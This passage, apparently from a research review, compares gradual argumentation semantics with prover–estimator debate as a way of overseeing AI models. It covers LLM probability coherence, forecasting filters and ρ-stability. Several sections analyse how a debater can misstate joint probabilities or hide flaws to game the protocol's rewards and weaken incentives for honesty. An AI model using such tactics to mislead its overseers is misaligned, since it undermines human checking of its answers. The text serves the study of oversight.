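Gradual strengths and probabilities can also be combined. In *Graduality in Probabilistic Argumentation Frameworks*, Spaans and Doder (2023) start with uncertainty about which arguments and attacks belong in the graph, then define the probability that an argument has each possible strength. An approach like this could handle the hidden flaw. Suppose there are twenty equally likely graphs, each with one full-strength attack from a different failed step. DF-QuAD gives the conclusion a strength of 0 in every graph, so its average strength is also 0. The distribution over graphs captures the fact that exactly one step has failed, as the estimator's joint distribution does in a debate.

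*Belief Function Propagation in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Thieyre, Beynier and colleagues, 2026) is the most recent attempt to carry uncertainty through a gradual semantics, but it still leaves out dependence. It is motivated by online debates, where each argument's starting weight is uncertain because few people vote on it. An earlier method passed only the lowest and highest possible averages of each weight up the graph. Thieyre and colleagues show that this can be overconfident, because computing a result from average weights generally does not give the average result.

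For example, suppose an argument starts at 1 and its only attacker is equally likely to have a strength of 0 or 1. Under Quadratic Energy, the argument ends at 1 or 0.5, which averages 0.75. Using the attacker's average strength of 0.5 instead gives 0.8. Thieyre and colleagues avoid this discrepancy by passing up a distribution of possible values, which they approximate to reduce computation. They assume that the starting weights are independent and acknowledge that this ignores possible correlations. They consider the assumption reasonable when votes come from unknown or varied sources, and expect joint modelling to require much more computation. The assumption would be hard to justify on a platform where a hundred people vote on ten arguments after reading the same newspaper article.

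### Whether models' confidences obey the rules

Both methods increasingly take their numbers from language models, so it matters whether those numbers behave like probabilities. *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs* (Freedman and Toni, 2025) tests whether language models' estimates follow two basic rules. Monotonicity requires a more specific claim to be no more probable than a general one that includes it. Complementarity requires the probabilities of a claim and its negation to add up to 1.

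The researchers had GPT-4o write claims whose truth is uncertain, with target probabilities from about 10% to about 90% in steps of 10 points. Removing near-duplicates and unsuitable items left 517 claims. GPT-4o also wrote a negation, a more specific version and a more general version of each claim. The researchers checked all of these by hand and rejected changes that made the test too easy. For example, one base claim was that left-handed people have a slightly higher average IQ than right-handed people. Adding that left-handed people are also more than twice as tall would have been a logically valid but silly way to make it more specific.

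They used 117 of the sets to choose prompts and the other 400 to test six models. A seventh, GPT-4o, rated only 100 sets because of the cost. There were three main ways of getting a probability: asking directly, asking the model to reason step by step, and building a two-layer argument tree that DF-QuAD then evaluated. The averages over the seven models were:

| | Asked directly | Step by step | Argument tree |
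|---|---|---|---|
| More specific claim got a lower number | 58.4% | 57.6% | 58.2% |
| More general claim got a higher number | 71.8% | 72.9% | 72.6% |
| Claim and negation missed a total of 1 by over 0.05 | 85.6% | 86.3% | 83.3% |
| Missed by over 0.15 | 64.0% | 64.6% | 59.9% |

Random numbers without ties would get the first two comparisons right half the time. The argument trees made little difference on average, and their effect varied by model. With Llama 3, they cut the share of large complementarity errors from 90.5% to 61.5%. With the original Gemma, they raised it from 50.2% to 74.8%. The best first-row result with trees was 69.2%, from GPT-4o mini. Freedman and Toni also tried weighting each number a model might have given by the probability of the corresponding words. This raised GPT-4o's first-row result from 66% to 76%, but GPT-4o still missed complementarity by over 0.15 for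 52% of claims.

The monotonicity test is a little strict, since it counts a tie as a failure and models may well give round numbers, which makes ties more likely. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may do better. The complementarity errors are more serious, because a gap of 0.15 is large for any use that treats the numbers as probabilities.

DF-QuAD doesn't cause those errors. Its strengths for a claim and its negation always add up to 1 if the negation's graph mirrors the original, with attackers and supporters swapped and the claim's base score subtracted from 1. The same is true of Quadratic Energy, but not of the Euler-based semantics, where six trials against three gave 0.911 and three against six gave 0.274, a total of 1.185. But a model that builds a new tree for the negation generates new arguments and new scores, which may not mirror the old ones.

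A debate doesn't guarantee coherence either, but it can penalize incoherence. Suppose an estimator gives a claim 0.7 and would give its negation 0.45. A prover who has said 0.7 is too high can offer the negation as her only subclaim, with NOT as the aggregator. The estimator's 0.45 then implies 0.55 for the original claim, so she gains 0.15 times the round's multiplier. She needs to predict the direction of the mismatch, but a prover who can do that would find many mismatches to exploit in models like these.

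### Strengths that were never probabilities

People who work on gradual argumentation could fairly object that these comparisons judge their numbers by a standard they never adopted. A starting weight may represent reliability or votes, but Thieyre and colleagues note that it may also represent an initial bias towards accepting the argument. Prakken distinguishes logical strength (how well the premises and the other available arguments support a conclusion), dialectical strength (how well an argument holds up in a critical discussion) and rhetorical strength (how well an argument persuades an audience).

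An argument with fewer points to attack can still be less persuasive. An argument that goes straight from p to q has fewer such points than one that goes from p to r and then to q, but an audience may accept both of the smaller steps and reject the direct one. A probability of truth would not measure how open an argument is to attack or how persuasive it is.

Rago and colleagues give an engineering design example about how to control a room's ventilation. One option is a building management system, which would save energy and might suit elderly occupants who need simple settings. Three objections attack the point about elderly occupants: user controls are fairly simple, those who struggle will probably have carers, and the building is meant for young professionals. The other option is to let users control the ventilation, with one argument for it and one against. If every option and argument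 starts at 0.5, the management system ends at 0.766 and user control at 0.5. (The published figures come from DF-QuAD's predecessor, but DF-QuAD gives the same ones here.) The two strengths add up to more than 1, which would be an error if they were probabilities of rival options but isn't a problem when they are used only to rank them.

*Many-valued Argumentation, Conditionals and a Probabilistic Semantics for Gradual Argumentation* (2022) turns strengths into probabilities for one class of semantics. It uses Lotfi Zadeh's idea of the probability of a fuzzy event, which is the average degree to which the event holds. This requires someone to add a probability distribution to the strengths.

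The objection is convincing for votes and design options, but it is weaker for the recent systems that check claims. Freedman and colleagues prompt the model for a "likelihood" and tell it that its estimates should be well calibrated. *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks* (2022) likewise uses DF-QuAD in its method for arguments about forecasts, which it describes as inherently probabilistic. If a method takes calibrated probabilities and returns a verdict on truth, it is reasonable to ask whether it combines them by the rules of probability. Whether DF-QuAD does so depends on the graph, the base score and the independence of the inputs.

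### Objections and replies

Gradual semantics can represent arguments about arguments, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge are missing from their protocol.

In the drug trial example, the objection that patients knew which treatment they were getting lowered the claim's strength from 0.95 to 0.68 under DF-QuAD. If someone replies that the trial counted deaths, which patients' expectations are unlikely to affect, and the reply has a strength of 0.8, the objection's strength falls from 0.6 to 0.12. The trial's strength then rises back to 0.792 and the claim's to 0.896. A reader can see the objection, the reply and how much each changed the claim's strength. In the ventilation example, the management system would have scored 0.875 if nobody had questioned the point about elderly occupants.

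If the estimator in a debate thinks that the patients' expectations explain the result, he can only give a low probability to the subclaim that the trial shows a benefit. The prover may respond by splitting that subclaim into "patients who took the drug lived longer" and "their expectations don't explain this", but she has to think of the second part herself. The judge may never hear why the estimator was doubtful. This is acceptable if the debate is only meant to reward correct answers in training, but a person who has to act on the answer would probably want to know the reason.

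A graph also works without ground truth, whereas a debate needs a judge to answer yes or no on the final subclaims. Freedman and colleagues point out that many claims are under-determined and may have no straightforward truth value. For example, a judge can't settle whether occupants' satisfaction matters more than saving energy by splitting the question into yes-or-no facts. In the graph, people who disagree about this can give the satisfaction and energy arguments different base scores and see whether their preferred option changes.

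## How a wrong number is challenged

Letting people enter their own base scores is useful when they disagree about what matters, but some scores are wrong. For example, a model might rate the single drug trial at 0.9 when trials of that kind show a benefit only 60% of the time.

In a debate, a prover who has noticed this calls the 0.9 too high and sends the trial to the judge. She gains 0.9 in the 40% of cases where the trial fails and loses 0.1 in the rest, an average gain of 0.3. The estimator loses the same amount, so training pushes him towards 0.6. A prover who called the 0.9 too low would lose 0.3 on average. If the claim she disputes is higher in the tree, she bets first against the estimator's estimates for the claims below it, and the judge comes in only at the end.

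### Bets and edits

In a graph, an opponent can dispute the trial's base score or attach an attacker to the trial. To lower the trial's strength from 0.9 to 0.6, the attacker needs a strength of 0.33 under DF-QuAD and 0.71 under Quadratic Energy. Under the Euler-based semantics no attacker can do it, because the trial's strength can't fall below 0.81. So an opponent who knows the right number also has to know the formula to make the graph produce it. The attacker needs a base score too, which somebody else may dispute. The exchange ends when people stop adding arguments, even if nobody has checked the trial.

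There is also no reward for being right or penalty for being wrong. Under DF-QuAD, an opponent can attach a baseless objection with a strength of 0.9 and, without penalty, cut the trial's strength to 0.09.

A correct edit can also have almost no effect on the main claim. Suppose someone shows that one of the six favourable trials in the nine-trial case was fraudulent and sets its score to 0. Quadratic Energy lowers the main claim's score from 0.940 to 0.882, and the Euler-based semantics lowers it from 0.911 to 0.814, but DF-QuAD leaves it at 0.5005. In a debate, a prover who knows about the fraud earns 0.9 by sending that trial to the judge, because the bet measures the error in the trial's number, however little the trial matters to the conclusion.

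### Forecasts that have to match their reasons

The nearest thing to a challenge inside argumentation may be a consistency check on forecasters. In *Forecasting Argumentation Frameworks*, Irwin, Rago and Toni have a group argue about one proposed probability at a time. Members can add arguments that the probability should be higher or lower, and then points for and against those arguments. Each member votes between 0 and 1 on the points, but not on the "higher" and "lower" arguments themselves. DF-QuAD computes the strengths of those, starting each at a neutral 0.5 and using the member's votes as base scores for the points. The member's confidence score is

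C = average strength of the "higher" arguments − average strength of the "lower" arguments

The member then gives a forecast, which has to pass three rules:

1. If C is negative, the forecast must be below the proposed probability.
2. If C is positive, it must be above it.
3. The change, as a fraction of the proposed probability, can't be larger than C without its sign.

Their example is a proposal that the Tokyo Olympics have a 75% chance of cancellation or postponement, based on a poll in which 80% of the Japanese public wanted the Games cancelled. A member called Alice has a confidence score of −0.5. The paper doesn't list the votes behind that score, but these would produce it:

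| Argument about the 75% | Points beneath it and Alice's votes | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Lower: the organisers and the government will ignore the public | Two objections, 0 each | 0.5 |
| Lower: the poll comes from an unreliable source | One supporting point, 1 | 1 |
| Higher: opposition parties will use the poll to press for cancellation | One supporting point, 0.5, and one objection, 1 | 0.25 |

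The "lower" arguments average 0.75, and subtracting that from 0.25 gives −0.5, so Alice can forecast anything from 37.5% up to just under 75%. If she tries 80% or 20%, the system blocks her until she changes her forecast, changes her votes or adds an argument, which everyone else must then vote on.

The third rule's result depends on how the question is worded. Suppose the proposal had been a 25% chance that the Games go ahead as planned. With the same votes, Alice's score is +0.5, and she can raise the 25% by at most half, to 37.5%. The lowest chance of cancellation or postponement she can reach is then 62.5%, whereas under the original wording she could reach 37.5%.

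To test the rules, the researchers replayed four past debates from Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, using 698 forecasts and 1,072 comments by 242 users. The users never voted. Software inferred a vote of 1 or 0 where a user had approved or disapproved of an argument, and filled in 0.5 everywhere else, which was the most common case. The rules blocked 82% of the forecasts, and the researchers replaced each of these with the nearest one allowed. The resulting Brier scores, where lower is better, were:

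| Debate | Original forecasts | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.119 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.174 | 0.216 |
| 3 | 0.023 | 0.012 |
| 4 | 0.552 | 0.526 |

The paper reports an average reduction of 33%, which doesn't follow from these figures. Three debates improved, by 22% on average, and the second debate got 24% worse. The plain average over all four falls only from 0.217 to 0.214.

Even the improvements may have had little to do with the arguments. The researchers set each proposal to the average of the forecasts that users had made in that period, so nearly every correction moved a forecast towards the group's average. That alone tends to reduce squared error when forecasts are scattered. The experiment had no comparison that moved forecasts towards the average without using the arguments.

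The rules check coherence, meaning that a forecast fits the forecaster's own view of the arguments, but they don't check truth. If Alice believes a false story about the pollster and forecasts accordingly, her forecast passes. Someone who forecasts well for a reason missing from the graph may be blocked, but can get the forecast accepted by adjusting a vote. The early rounds of a prover–estimator debate also check only consistency, but the last round involves the judge.

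A forecast can eventually be checked against whether the event happened. Irwin, Rago and Toni propose using these outcomes to weight each member's forecast by 1 minus that member's past Brier score. The penalty is mild. Someone who always says 50% has a Brier score of 0.25 and so a weight of 0.75, against 1 for a perfect forecaster. The experiment couldn't include the weights because the users' records weren't available. The weights depend only on forecast accuracy, so a member who forecasts well loses no weight for voting badly on the arguments.

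### Coherence as a filter

*Argumentatively Coherent Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) gives a later, simpler version of the test. A forecaster agrees or disagrees with each argument, and disagreeing turns a support into an attack and vice versa. DF-QuAD then computes the strength of the claim about the future. The forecast must be above a chosen threshold if the strength is above 0.5, and below it if the strength is below 0.5. With a threshold of 50%, someone who rejects the only argument for an event, accepts the only argument against it and still forecasts 85% fails the test.

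Gorur and colleagues applied this to language models on 2,923 claims from Good Judgment Open. Each model gave a forecast, then wrote one argument for the claim and one against it and scored both. The researchers kept only the forecasts that agreed with the arguments. The last column below isn't in the paper but follows, approximately, from the others:

| Model | Accuracy on all claims | Claims kept | Accuracy on those kept | Accuracy on those dropped |
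|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 69% | 1,716 | 80% | 53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 1,294 | 82% | 69% |
| Mixtral | 75% | 1,693 | 78% | 71% |
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 1,621 | 80% | 73% |

When GPT-4o mini's forecasts conflicted with its own arguments, they were little better than chance, so a conflict was a useful warning. The other three models' forecasts were still right about 70% of the time in such cases. Reversing the forecasts that the filter dropped, so that they matched the arguments, would have made all four models less accurate on those claims.

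The same paper reports two studies with people. At a London festival in June 2024, visitors forecast three events, and filtering moved their average closer to figures from a betting market or the forecasting site Metaculus. The same figures also set the filter's threshold, and on one question only 6 of 54 people passed the filter. In an online study, 46 participants judged whether a fictional forecaster's predictions were reasonable given his votes. They accepted 120 of 184 predictions, while the rule accepted 56, and their judgements matched the rule in only 52% of cases. Gorur and colleagues conclude that forecasting tools should enforce coherence because people don't apply it naturally. Perhaps the participants also allowed for reasons that the graph left out.

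Two scorers may give the same argument different base scores, and coherence doesn't show which is right. *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting* (Gorur, Rago and Toni, 2025) merges similar arguments from several models and takes the average or maximum of their scores, without checking which model had better grounds. If one model rates an objection at 0.2 and another at 0.7, the merged objection gets 0.45 or 0.7.

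Averaging usually gave more accurate forecasts than taking the maximum. Merging often beat at least one of the models involved, but it could also do worse than both. With two layers of arguments and a neutral starting score for each claim, Mixtral was right on 56% of the Good Judgment Open claims and Llama 3 on 63%, but their averaged graph was right on only 43%. Adding news articles sometimes helped more than adding a second model. On 388 Metaculus questions, giving Gemma 2 summaries of relevant articles raised its accuracy from 68% to as much as 81%.

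### Where the scores come from

Most argumentative language models get their base scores by asking the model how confident it is. Zhou, Dejl and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification Methods in Argumentative Large Language Models*, compared this with three more elaborate methods, all of which have the model write ten responses and measure how much they differ:

- Semantic entropy groups responses with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups.
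- Eccentricity uses a second model to judge which responses imply one another, then measures how far they lie from a common centre.
- LUQ, short for long-text uncertainty quantification, also uses a second model, but counts contradictions between responses as well as agreement.

The researchers used the three sets of 500 claims from Freedman and colleagues with Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and GPT-4o mini. Trees had one or two layers, and each claim started at 0.5 or at the model's own estimate, which makes 36 set-ups. Simply asking the model gave the highest accuracy in 25 of them, including one tie with LUQ. In the rest, it trailed the best method by at most 2.8 percentage points, and the difference was never significant. LUQ came first in 10 set-ups, and semantic entropy and eccentricity in one each, though semantic entropy couldn't run on GPT-4o mini. With GPT-4o mini, one layer and a neutral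 start, accuracy on the misconceptions was 74.8% with simply asking, 61.0% with LUQ and 51.2% with eccentricity.

The models were small and each set-up ran once. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to the elaborate methods, because their raw scores don't fall between 0 and 1. Zhou and colleagues sorted the scores into 20 equal-sized groups and spread the groups over that range, which they think probably reduced accuracy.

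They present it as an advantage that this test needs a correct answer only for the main claim, not for each argument. But errors in the base scores can then cancel out. Suppose the argument for a neutral claim deserves 0.4 and the argument against it deserves 0.1. A model that overrates both by 0.5 gives them 0.9 and 0.6. DF-QuAD returns 0.65 either way, so the verdict's accuracy and Brier score don't change. In recursive debate, a prover facing an estimator that overrated arguments this way would call every number too high and gain from each challenge.

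Wadhwa, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *ART* (short for Adaptive Reasoning Trees), do test arguments against one another. A judge model compares every argument for a claim with every argument against it and picks the more persuasive of each pair. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way of rating competitors from their match results, turns these choices into a rating θ for each argument, such that

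probability that a beats b = θ_a / (θ_a + θ_b)

The system mixes this rating with the score that the judge model first gave the argument:

new score = (1 − λ) × first score + λ × θ

where λ sets how much the contests count. A formula like DF-QuAD then combines the new scores. In the paper's example, arguments for and against a medical claim start level, and the contest moves them to 0.7 and 0.4. For a claim starting at 0.5, the published equations give 0.65, which changes the verdict to "true". (The paper's illustration has 0.8.)

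Wadhwa and colleagues report better accuracy than the original argumentative language models, especially when Llama 3.3 70B, rather than the model that wrote the arguments, acts as judge. Some of that gain may come from the larger model's own knowledge. Their main comparison used one argument on each side, so each tournament was a single match.

A contest can show that one argument is better than another, but not that either is good. The ratings under a claim add up to 1, so nine arguments average 0.11 each whether they are all excellent or all terrible. The judge model also picks arguments for their persuasiveness, which Prakken calls rhetorical strength, and nobody checks its choices against the facts.

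### Betting against base scores

None of these systems penalizes a scorer for a bad score, but it would be easy to add bets that do. One model would assign the base scores. A second would pick an argument and claim that its score is too high or too low, and a judge would settle the bet as in the last round of a prover–estimator debate.

This works only if someone can settle the argument. A judge could look up whether the pollster in the Olympics example has a record of failure. Scores that mix accuracy with relevance, like those of Freedman and colleagues, would need two rulings, and the relevance of a true argument is often a matter of degree. In the ventilation example, no fact settles how much ease of use should count. The players could bet on how a panel would vote, much as Christiano's players bet on what Judy would conclude, but the scores would then be predictions of the panel's vote.

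Often people can settle only the main claim, so the system needs a rule for dividing blame among the base scores. One natural rule would blame each score in proportion to how much a small change in it would have moved the claim. For the nine trials, DF-QuAD would then blame each of the three unfavourable trials a thousand times as much as each of the six favourable ones, because the combined strength of the favourable trials is closer to its maximum and changing one of them has less effect. Quadratic Energy would blame all nine equally. Neither division depends on which trial somebody misread. Prover–estimator debate doesn't need to divide blame, because each debate gives the judge one subclaim, which the prover chooses because its probability is wrong.

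The conclusion's final strength can also be wrong when every base score is right, for example when someone draws the twenty-step proof as twenty separate supporters. Anyone who bets against the individual steps will only break even. To expose the mistake, a challenger has to bet on the conclusion's final strength, with whoever drew the links or chose the formula covering the loss if it is wrong. In a debate, the prover already bears that risk because she chooses the subclaims and loses if they don't settle the claim above them.

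## The stability assumption behind the estimates

A prover can choose subclaims that settle the claim, answer them all correctly, and still earn less than she should. With stakes suited to the nine trials, for example, an estimator facing a correct twenty-step proof does better by denying its conclusion than by accepting it. The completeness guarantee therefore needs a limit on how much small errors in the subclaims' probabilities can change the probability of the claim that depends on them.

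### The condition

Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this limit ρ-stability. Suppose a claim has q subclaims whose correct values are z*₁ to z*_q, each 1 for true or 0 for false. The decomposition is ρ-stable if every joint distribution over the subclaims obeys this rule:

if |P(zᵢ = 1) − z*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every subclaim i, then P(the aggregator's output is wrong) ≤ ρ × ε

For the nine trials, ρ is 3, so if no trial's marginal probability is off by more than 0.1, the majority is wrong with probability at most 0.3. The earlier distribution in which errors come in pairs, which gave the claim a probability of 0.70, reaches this limit.

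The rule restricts only the subclaims' marginal probabilities because, as that example showed, the judge's answer on one subclaim can't show that a claim about which subclaims fail together is false. So the honest prover is protected only if the worst dependence between subclaims that the estimator could choose does limited damage.

ρ depends on the facts as well as on the aggregator. For an AND of twenty true steps, ρ is 20. If exactly one step is false, the conclusion is also false, and an estimator who wants the conclusion to come out true has to call the false step true. His error on that step is then at least as large as his error on the conclusion, so ρ is 1.

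### Finding the smallest ρ

Li and colleagues explain that the smallest ρ that works equals a quantity called fractional block sensitivity, and the July 2026 revision of the prover–estimator paper also notes this. This quantity comes from query complexity, the study of how many bits of an input an algorithm has to read.

A block is a set of subclaims, and it is sensitive if flipping all of them at once changes the aggregator's output. Fractional block sensitivity is the answer to a linear program, a problem of maximizing a sum under linear limits. Give each sensitive block B a weight w_B of at least 0, and make the total as large as possible:

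maximize Σ w_B, where for each subclaim the weights of the blocks containing it add up to at most 1

To connect this with ρ, we can treat the estimator's distribution as a random choice of which block of subclaims to get wrong. If each subclaim's marginal is off by at most ε, the probabilities of the blocks containing it sum to at most ε. Dividing the probabilities of the sensitive blocks by ε therefore gives weights that the linear program allows. These weights sum to the probability of a wrong output divided by ε, so that ratio can't exceed the program's maximum.

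The argument also works backwards. Multiply the best weights by ε, use the results as probabilities, and get everything right the rest of the time. Each subclaim is then off by at most ε, and the output is wrong with probability ε times the maximum. (This requires ε to be small enough for the probabilities to add up to at most 1. For a larger ε, the limit ρ × ε is above 1 and holds automatically.)

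For the nine trials, a sensitive block must contain at least two of the six favourable ones. There are 15 such pairs, and each favourable trial belongs to five of them. If every pair has a weight of 1/5, the weight on each favourable trial reaches its limit of 1, and the weights of all the pairs add up to 3.

The dual linear program confirms that no larger total is possible. It assigns each subclaim a nonnegative number so that the numbers in every sensitive block add up to at least 1, and it minimizes the sum over all subclaims. The weights can never add up to more than the sum for any such assignment. Assigning 1/2 to each favourable trial meets the condition and gives a sum of 3, so 3 is the exact maximum.

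For votes, the same method gives ρ = s/m, where s is the number of subclaims on the winning side and m is the minimum number of those that must flip to change the result.

| Aggregator and true values | Fewest errors that change the output | ρ |
|---|---|---|
| AND, 20 true steps | 1 | 20 |
| OR, all inputs true | all of them | 1 |
| Majority, 50 of 99 true | 1 | 50 |
| Majority, 6 of 9 true | 2 | 3 |
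| Majority, 66 of 99 true | 17 | about 3.9 |
| Majority, 99 of 99 true | 50 | about 2 |

Li and colleagues give 4 for a two-thirds majority, the value that 66 of 99 approaches as the number of votes grows. They also consider 50 of 99, where one wrong paper among the fifty would overturn the claim, so a checker must read all fifty.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare stability to sensitivity analysis in scientific meta-analyses, where researchers leave out one study at a time to see whether the conclusion changes. That test covers only single errors. The nine trials would pass it, since leaving out a favourable trial still leaves five of eight favourable. But misreading two trials can overturn the result.

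### Why honesty earns the guaranteed reward

The completeness proof follows one error down the tree. Let e_k be the distance between the truth and the estimator's probability for the current claim in round k. He then gives a distribution for the subclaims, and a_k is the probability that the aggregator's output comes out wrong under it. An honest prover knows which side of the truth his earlier probability is on, so her average reward in the round is

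r^k × (e_k − a_k)

She next pursues the subclaim whose marginal is furthest from the truth, which makes that error e_(k−1). Every other subclaim is off by no more than this, so stability limits a_k to ρ × e_(k−1). The stakes grow by the same factor ρ from one round to the next (r is 1/ρ), which gives

average reward in round k ≥ r^k × e_k − r^(k−1) × e_(k−1)

The amount subtracted in each round is the amount added in the next one. When the rounds are summed down to round 1, everything cancels except r^d × e_d − e_0. In round 0 the judge's answer is correct, so the prover gains e_0, and that cancels too. The opening contributes r^(d+1) × (1 − e_d), and her total is at least

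r^(d+1) + (r^d − r^(d+1)) × e_d

The second term can't be negative, so she gets at least r^(d+1), or 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

The proof needs a prover who can answer every subclaim and a decomposition that is ρ-stable at every claim the debate might reach. If even one claim partway down were not ρ-stable, the estimator could shrink his error faster than the stakes grow.

### An honest prover with a delicate proof

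Suppose the developers set r to 1/3 and the prover presents a correct twenty-step proof as a single layer. As in the nine-trial debate, the estimator loses 0.111 in the opening if he is honest, but only 0.022 if he gives the conclusion a probability of 0.2.

To support his estimate of 0.2, the estimator says that with probability 0.8 exactly one step is false, and that each step is equally likely to be the false one. The AND of the steps is then false with probability 0.8, so the prover gains nothing in round 1. Each step has a marginal probability of 0.96 of being true, so she gains only 0.04 from the judge. The estimator loses about 0.062 in total, but he would lose only 0.05 if he gave the conclusion probability 0.

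Deeper trees make this worse. With three layers, each an AND of twenty true subclaims, he can give the main claim 0 and spread the error until each smallest claim is off by only 1/8,000. An honest prover then earns 0.000125, when she should earn at least 1/81 (about 0.012). Her reward is about as small as the leftover gain η that the soundness theorem might allow a dishonest prover, so the rewards give little incentive for honesty.

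Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a lack of stability reduces usefulness but not safety. The soundness proof doesn't use stability, so for any prover there is an estimator who limits the prover's gains from wrong answers to η, however delicate or obfuscated her arguments are. But the developers lose the reward for correct answers that lack a stable argument.

Without stability, the theorem guarantees only that a prover that is often wrong can't earn the full honest reward from a well-trained estimator. It no longer guarantees that the trained prover will answer correctly. This is "safety" in a narrow sense, since it depends on the developers noticing the low reward and not relying on the model's answers.

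### What the correction changed

In the 2025 version of the protocol, the estimator gave probabilities one subclaim at a time, each conditional on the truth values already drawn for earlier subclaims. When the prover pursued a subclaim, its conditional probability went into the next round. The revision uses the marginal probability instead.

The proof with one hidden false step shows what could go wrong. This example isn't in either version, but it follows from the 2025 rules. An honest estimator says that exactly one of the twenty steps is false, so each draw marks one step false at random. In 19 draws out of 20, that step is among the first nineteen, which commits the estimator to probability 1 for the last step. The last step is actually true only 95% of the time, so a prover who says 1 is too high gains 0.05 on average. In the remaining draw, the first nineteen steps are all marked true,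 which commits the estimator to probability 0 for the last step, and a prover who says 0 is too low gains 0.95 on average.

Together these give her 0.095 per debate, although she knows nothing about where the flaw is. The estimator could prevent this by treating the steps as independent, but that would contradict the 0 he gave the conclusion. Under the revised rules, the last step keeps its marginal of 0.95 in every draw, and she gains nothing.

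The definition of stability had also been about conditional probabilities, so it had to change with the rules. Under the 2025 definition, an argument was stable if its output stayed nearly right whenever each conditional probability was within ε of the truth, whatever the earlier values were. This condition on the probabilities excludes errors with a common cause, because even if the first eight of nine favourable trials had all come out wrong, the ninth would still have to be right with probability at least 1 − ε.

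Under that restriction, errors can get smaller from subclaims to the claims they support. If nine trials all favour a drug and each conditional probability is off by at most 0.1, the majority result is wrong with probability at most 0.0009. The 2025 theorem assumed that errors at least halved at each layer.

Under the corrected definition, ρ is at least 1 for any claim that errors could overturn, so the guaranteed limit on the claim's error can't be smaller than the limit on its subclaims' errors. Such a claim has at least one sensitive block, and the estimator can get that whole block wrong with probability ε and everything right otherwise. Each subclaim is then off by at most ε, and the claim above is off by exactly ε. With nine unanimous trials, the limit on the claim's error is 1.8 times the limit on its subclaims' errors, because the estimator can spread his errors over different sets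 of five trials.

Theorem 8.3 of the 2025 version also gave a method for making arguments stable, adapted from John von Neumann's 1956 method for building reliable circuits out of unreliable parts. It replaced each question for the judge with a majority vote over independent pieces of evidence, then took majority votes over copies of each part of the argument, layer by layer. With nine copies at each of six layers, every original question would need 531,441 independent pieces of evidence.

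The revision drops this theorem, and the linear program shows why the recipe no longer works. Suppose each of the twenty steps rests on a vote over nine pieces of evidence that all support it. A step fails if the estimator gets five of its nine pieces wrong, which gives each step a sensitivity of 9/5. The twenty steps together have a ρ of 36, compared with 20 for the plain proof. So the votes make the argument less stable, because the estimator's errors on the evidence can coincide in any pattern.

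### Votes that fail together

Independence still matters without the theorem. Stability limits the damage an estimator can do by misstating how errors are related, but the judge's own errors may also share a cause. If people misread nine trials in the same way, the majority is wrong even when both debaters are honest.

The effect of dependence on a vote depends on the correlation c between the errors of any two voters. If each of n voters has an error with variance v, the variance of their average is

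v × (1 + (n − 1)c) / n

With independent voters it would be v/n. So n correlated votes have the same variance as this many independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

| Votes | c = 0.01 | c = 0.1 | c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 8.3 | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

The effective number of votes can never exceed 1/c, so with a correlation of 0.01, ten billion votes are no better than a hundred independent ones. *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, an unreviewed forum note from August 2026, applies this formula to the 2025 theorem. The formula is right, but it only compares variances, whereas the reliability of a majority vote depends on how often more than half the voters are wrong at once.

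That risk can be much larger than the effective number suggests. Suppose each voter is wrong 10% of the time. With a hundred independent voters, the chance that at least half are wrong is below one in 10²⁰. With a very large number of voters and a correlation of 0.01, it can be as high as 0.0056, or about one in 180. The second figure comes from Cantelli's inequality, which the note also uses. It limits the probability that a quantity with a known mean and variance exceeds its mean by a given amount.

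The note's main example is a shared blind spot. With a small probability, all the pieces of evidence fail together because they rely on the same bad source. Each piece still has the error rate a judge would expect, so checking pieces one at a time doesn't reveal the problem, and adding more pieces doesn't help.

The example is sound, but the note is wrong to call it the worst case. If all the votes fail together 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If each failure instead involves a different set of just over half the votes, the majority can be wrong almost 20% of the time, even though each vote still fails only 10% of the time. This matches the ρ of about 2 for a large unanimous vote.

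Brown-Cohen and colleagues warned in 2025 that asking the judge more questions of the same kind can't establish independence, which requires other knowledge about where the evidence comes from. They said independence also matters for safety under the voting recipe, because a vote over dependent evidence might not match the answer to the question it replaced.

The note suggests auditing past debates to estimate the correlation and distrusting any vote whose possible risk is too high. It acknowledges that a patient prover could build up a clean record first. The audit would also need roughly 38,000 independent pairs of answers with known errors to reduce the 95% margin of error on a correlation to 0.01.

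### Proofs and pooled evidence

Under the revised theory, the honest reward is much smaller for a mathematical proof than for a body of evidence. Every step of a proof has to hold, so ρ is at least 2 each time the prover splits a correct proof into parts. Repeatedly halving a proof of 524,288 steps until single steps remain takes nineteen layers, and the honest reward is 1/1,048,576. Six layers of nine-way votes involve a similar number of smallest claims, 531,441, but the honest reward is about 1/61 if every vote is unanimous and 1/2,187 if every vote is six to three.

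Li and colleagues think it natural to reject delicate arguments when every step depends on fuzzy human judgement. If people misjudge even one step in a hundred, a chain of several hundred steps is unlikely to be sound throughout. But this isn't a reason to distrust a formal proof whose steps a program can check without error. An estimator can still deny such a proof in a debate with little penalty, because the judge sees only one step. For such proofs, developers would do better to have the program check every step.

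Many real arguments both pool evidence and require several claims to be true. A case for approving a drug may pool dozens of trials on whether the drug works, but the drug must also be safe and the factory must make it properly. The pooled part may be stable, but when all three claims are true, requiring all of them at least triples the possible error.

### Whether this solves the original problem

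In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Barnes objected that her original problem of telling large honest arguments from obfuscated ones remains. She thought it a bit misleading to call the result "avoiding obfuscation", and she doubted that the protocol handled the examples she had started with.

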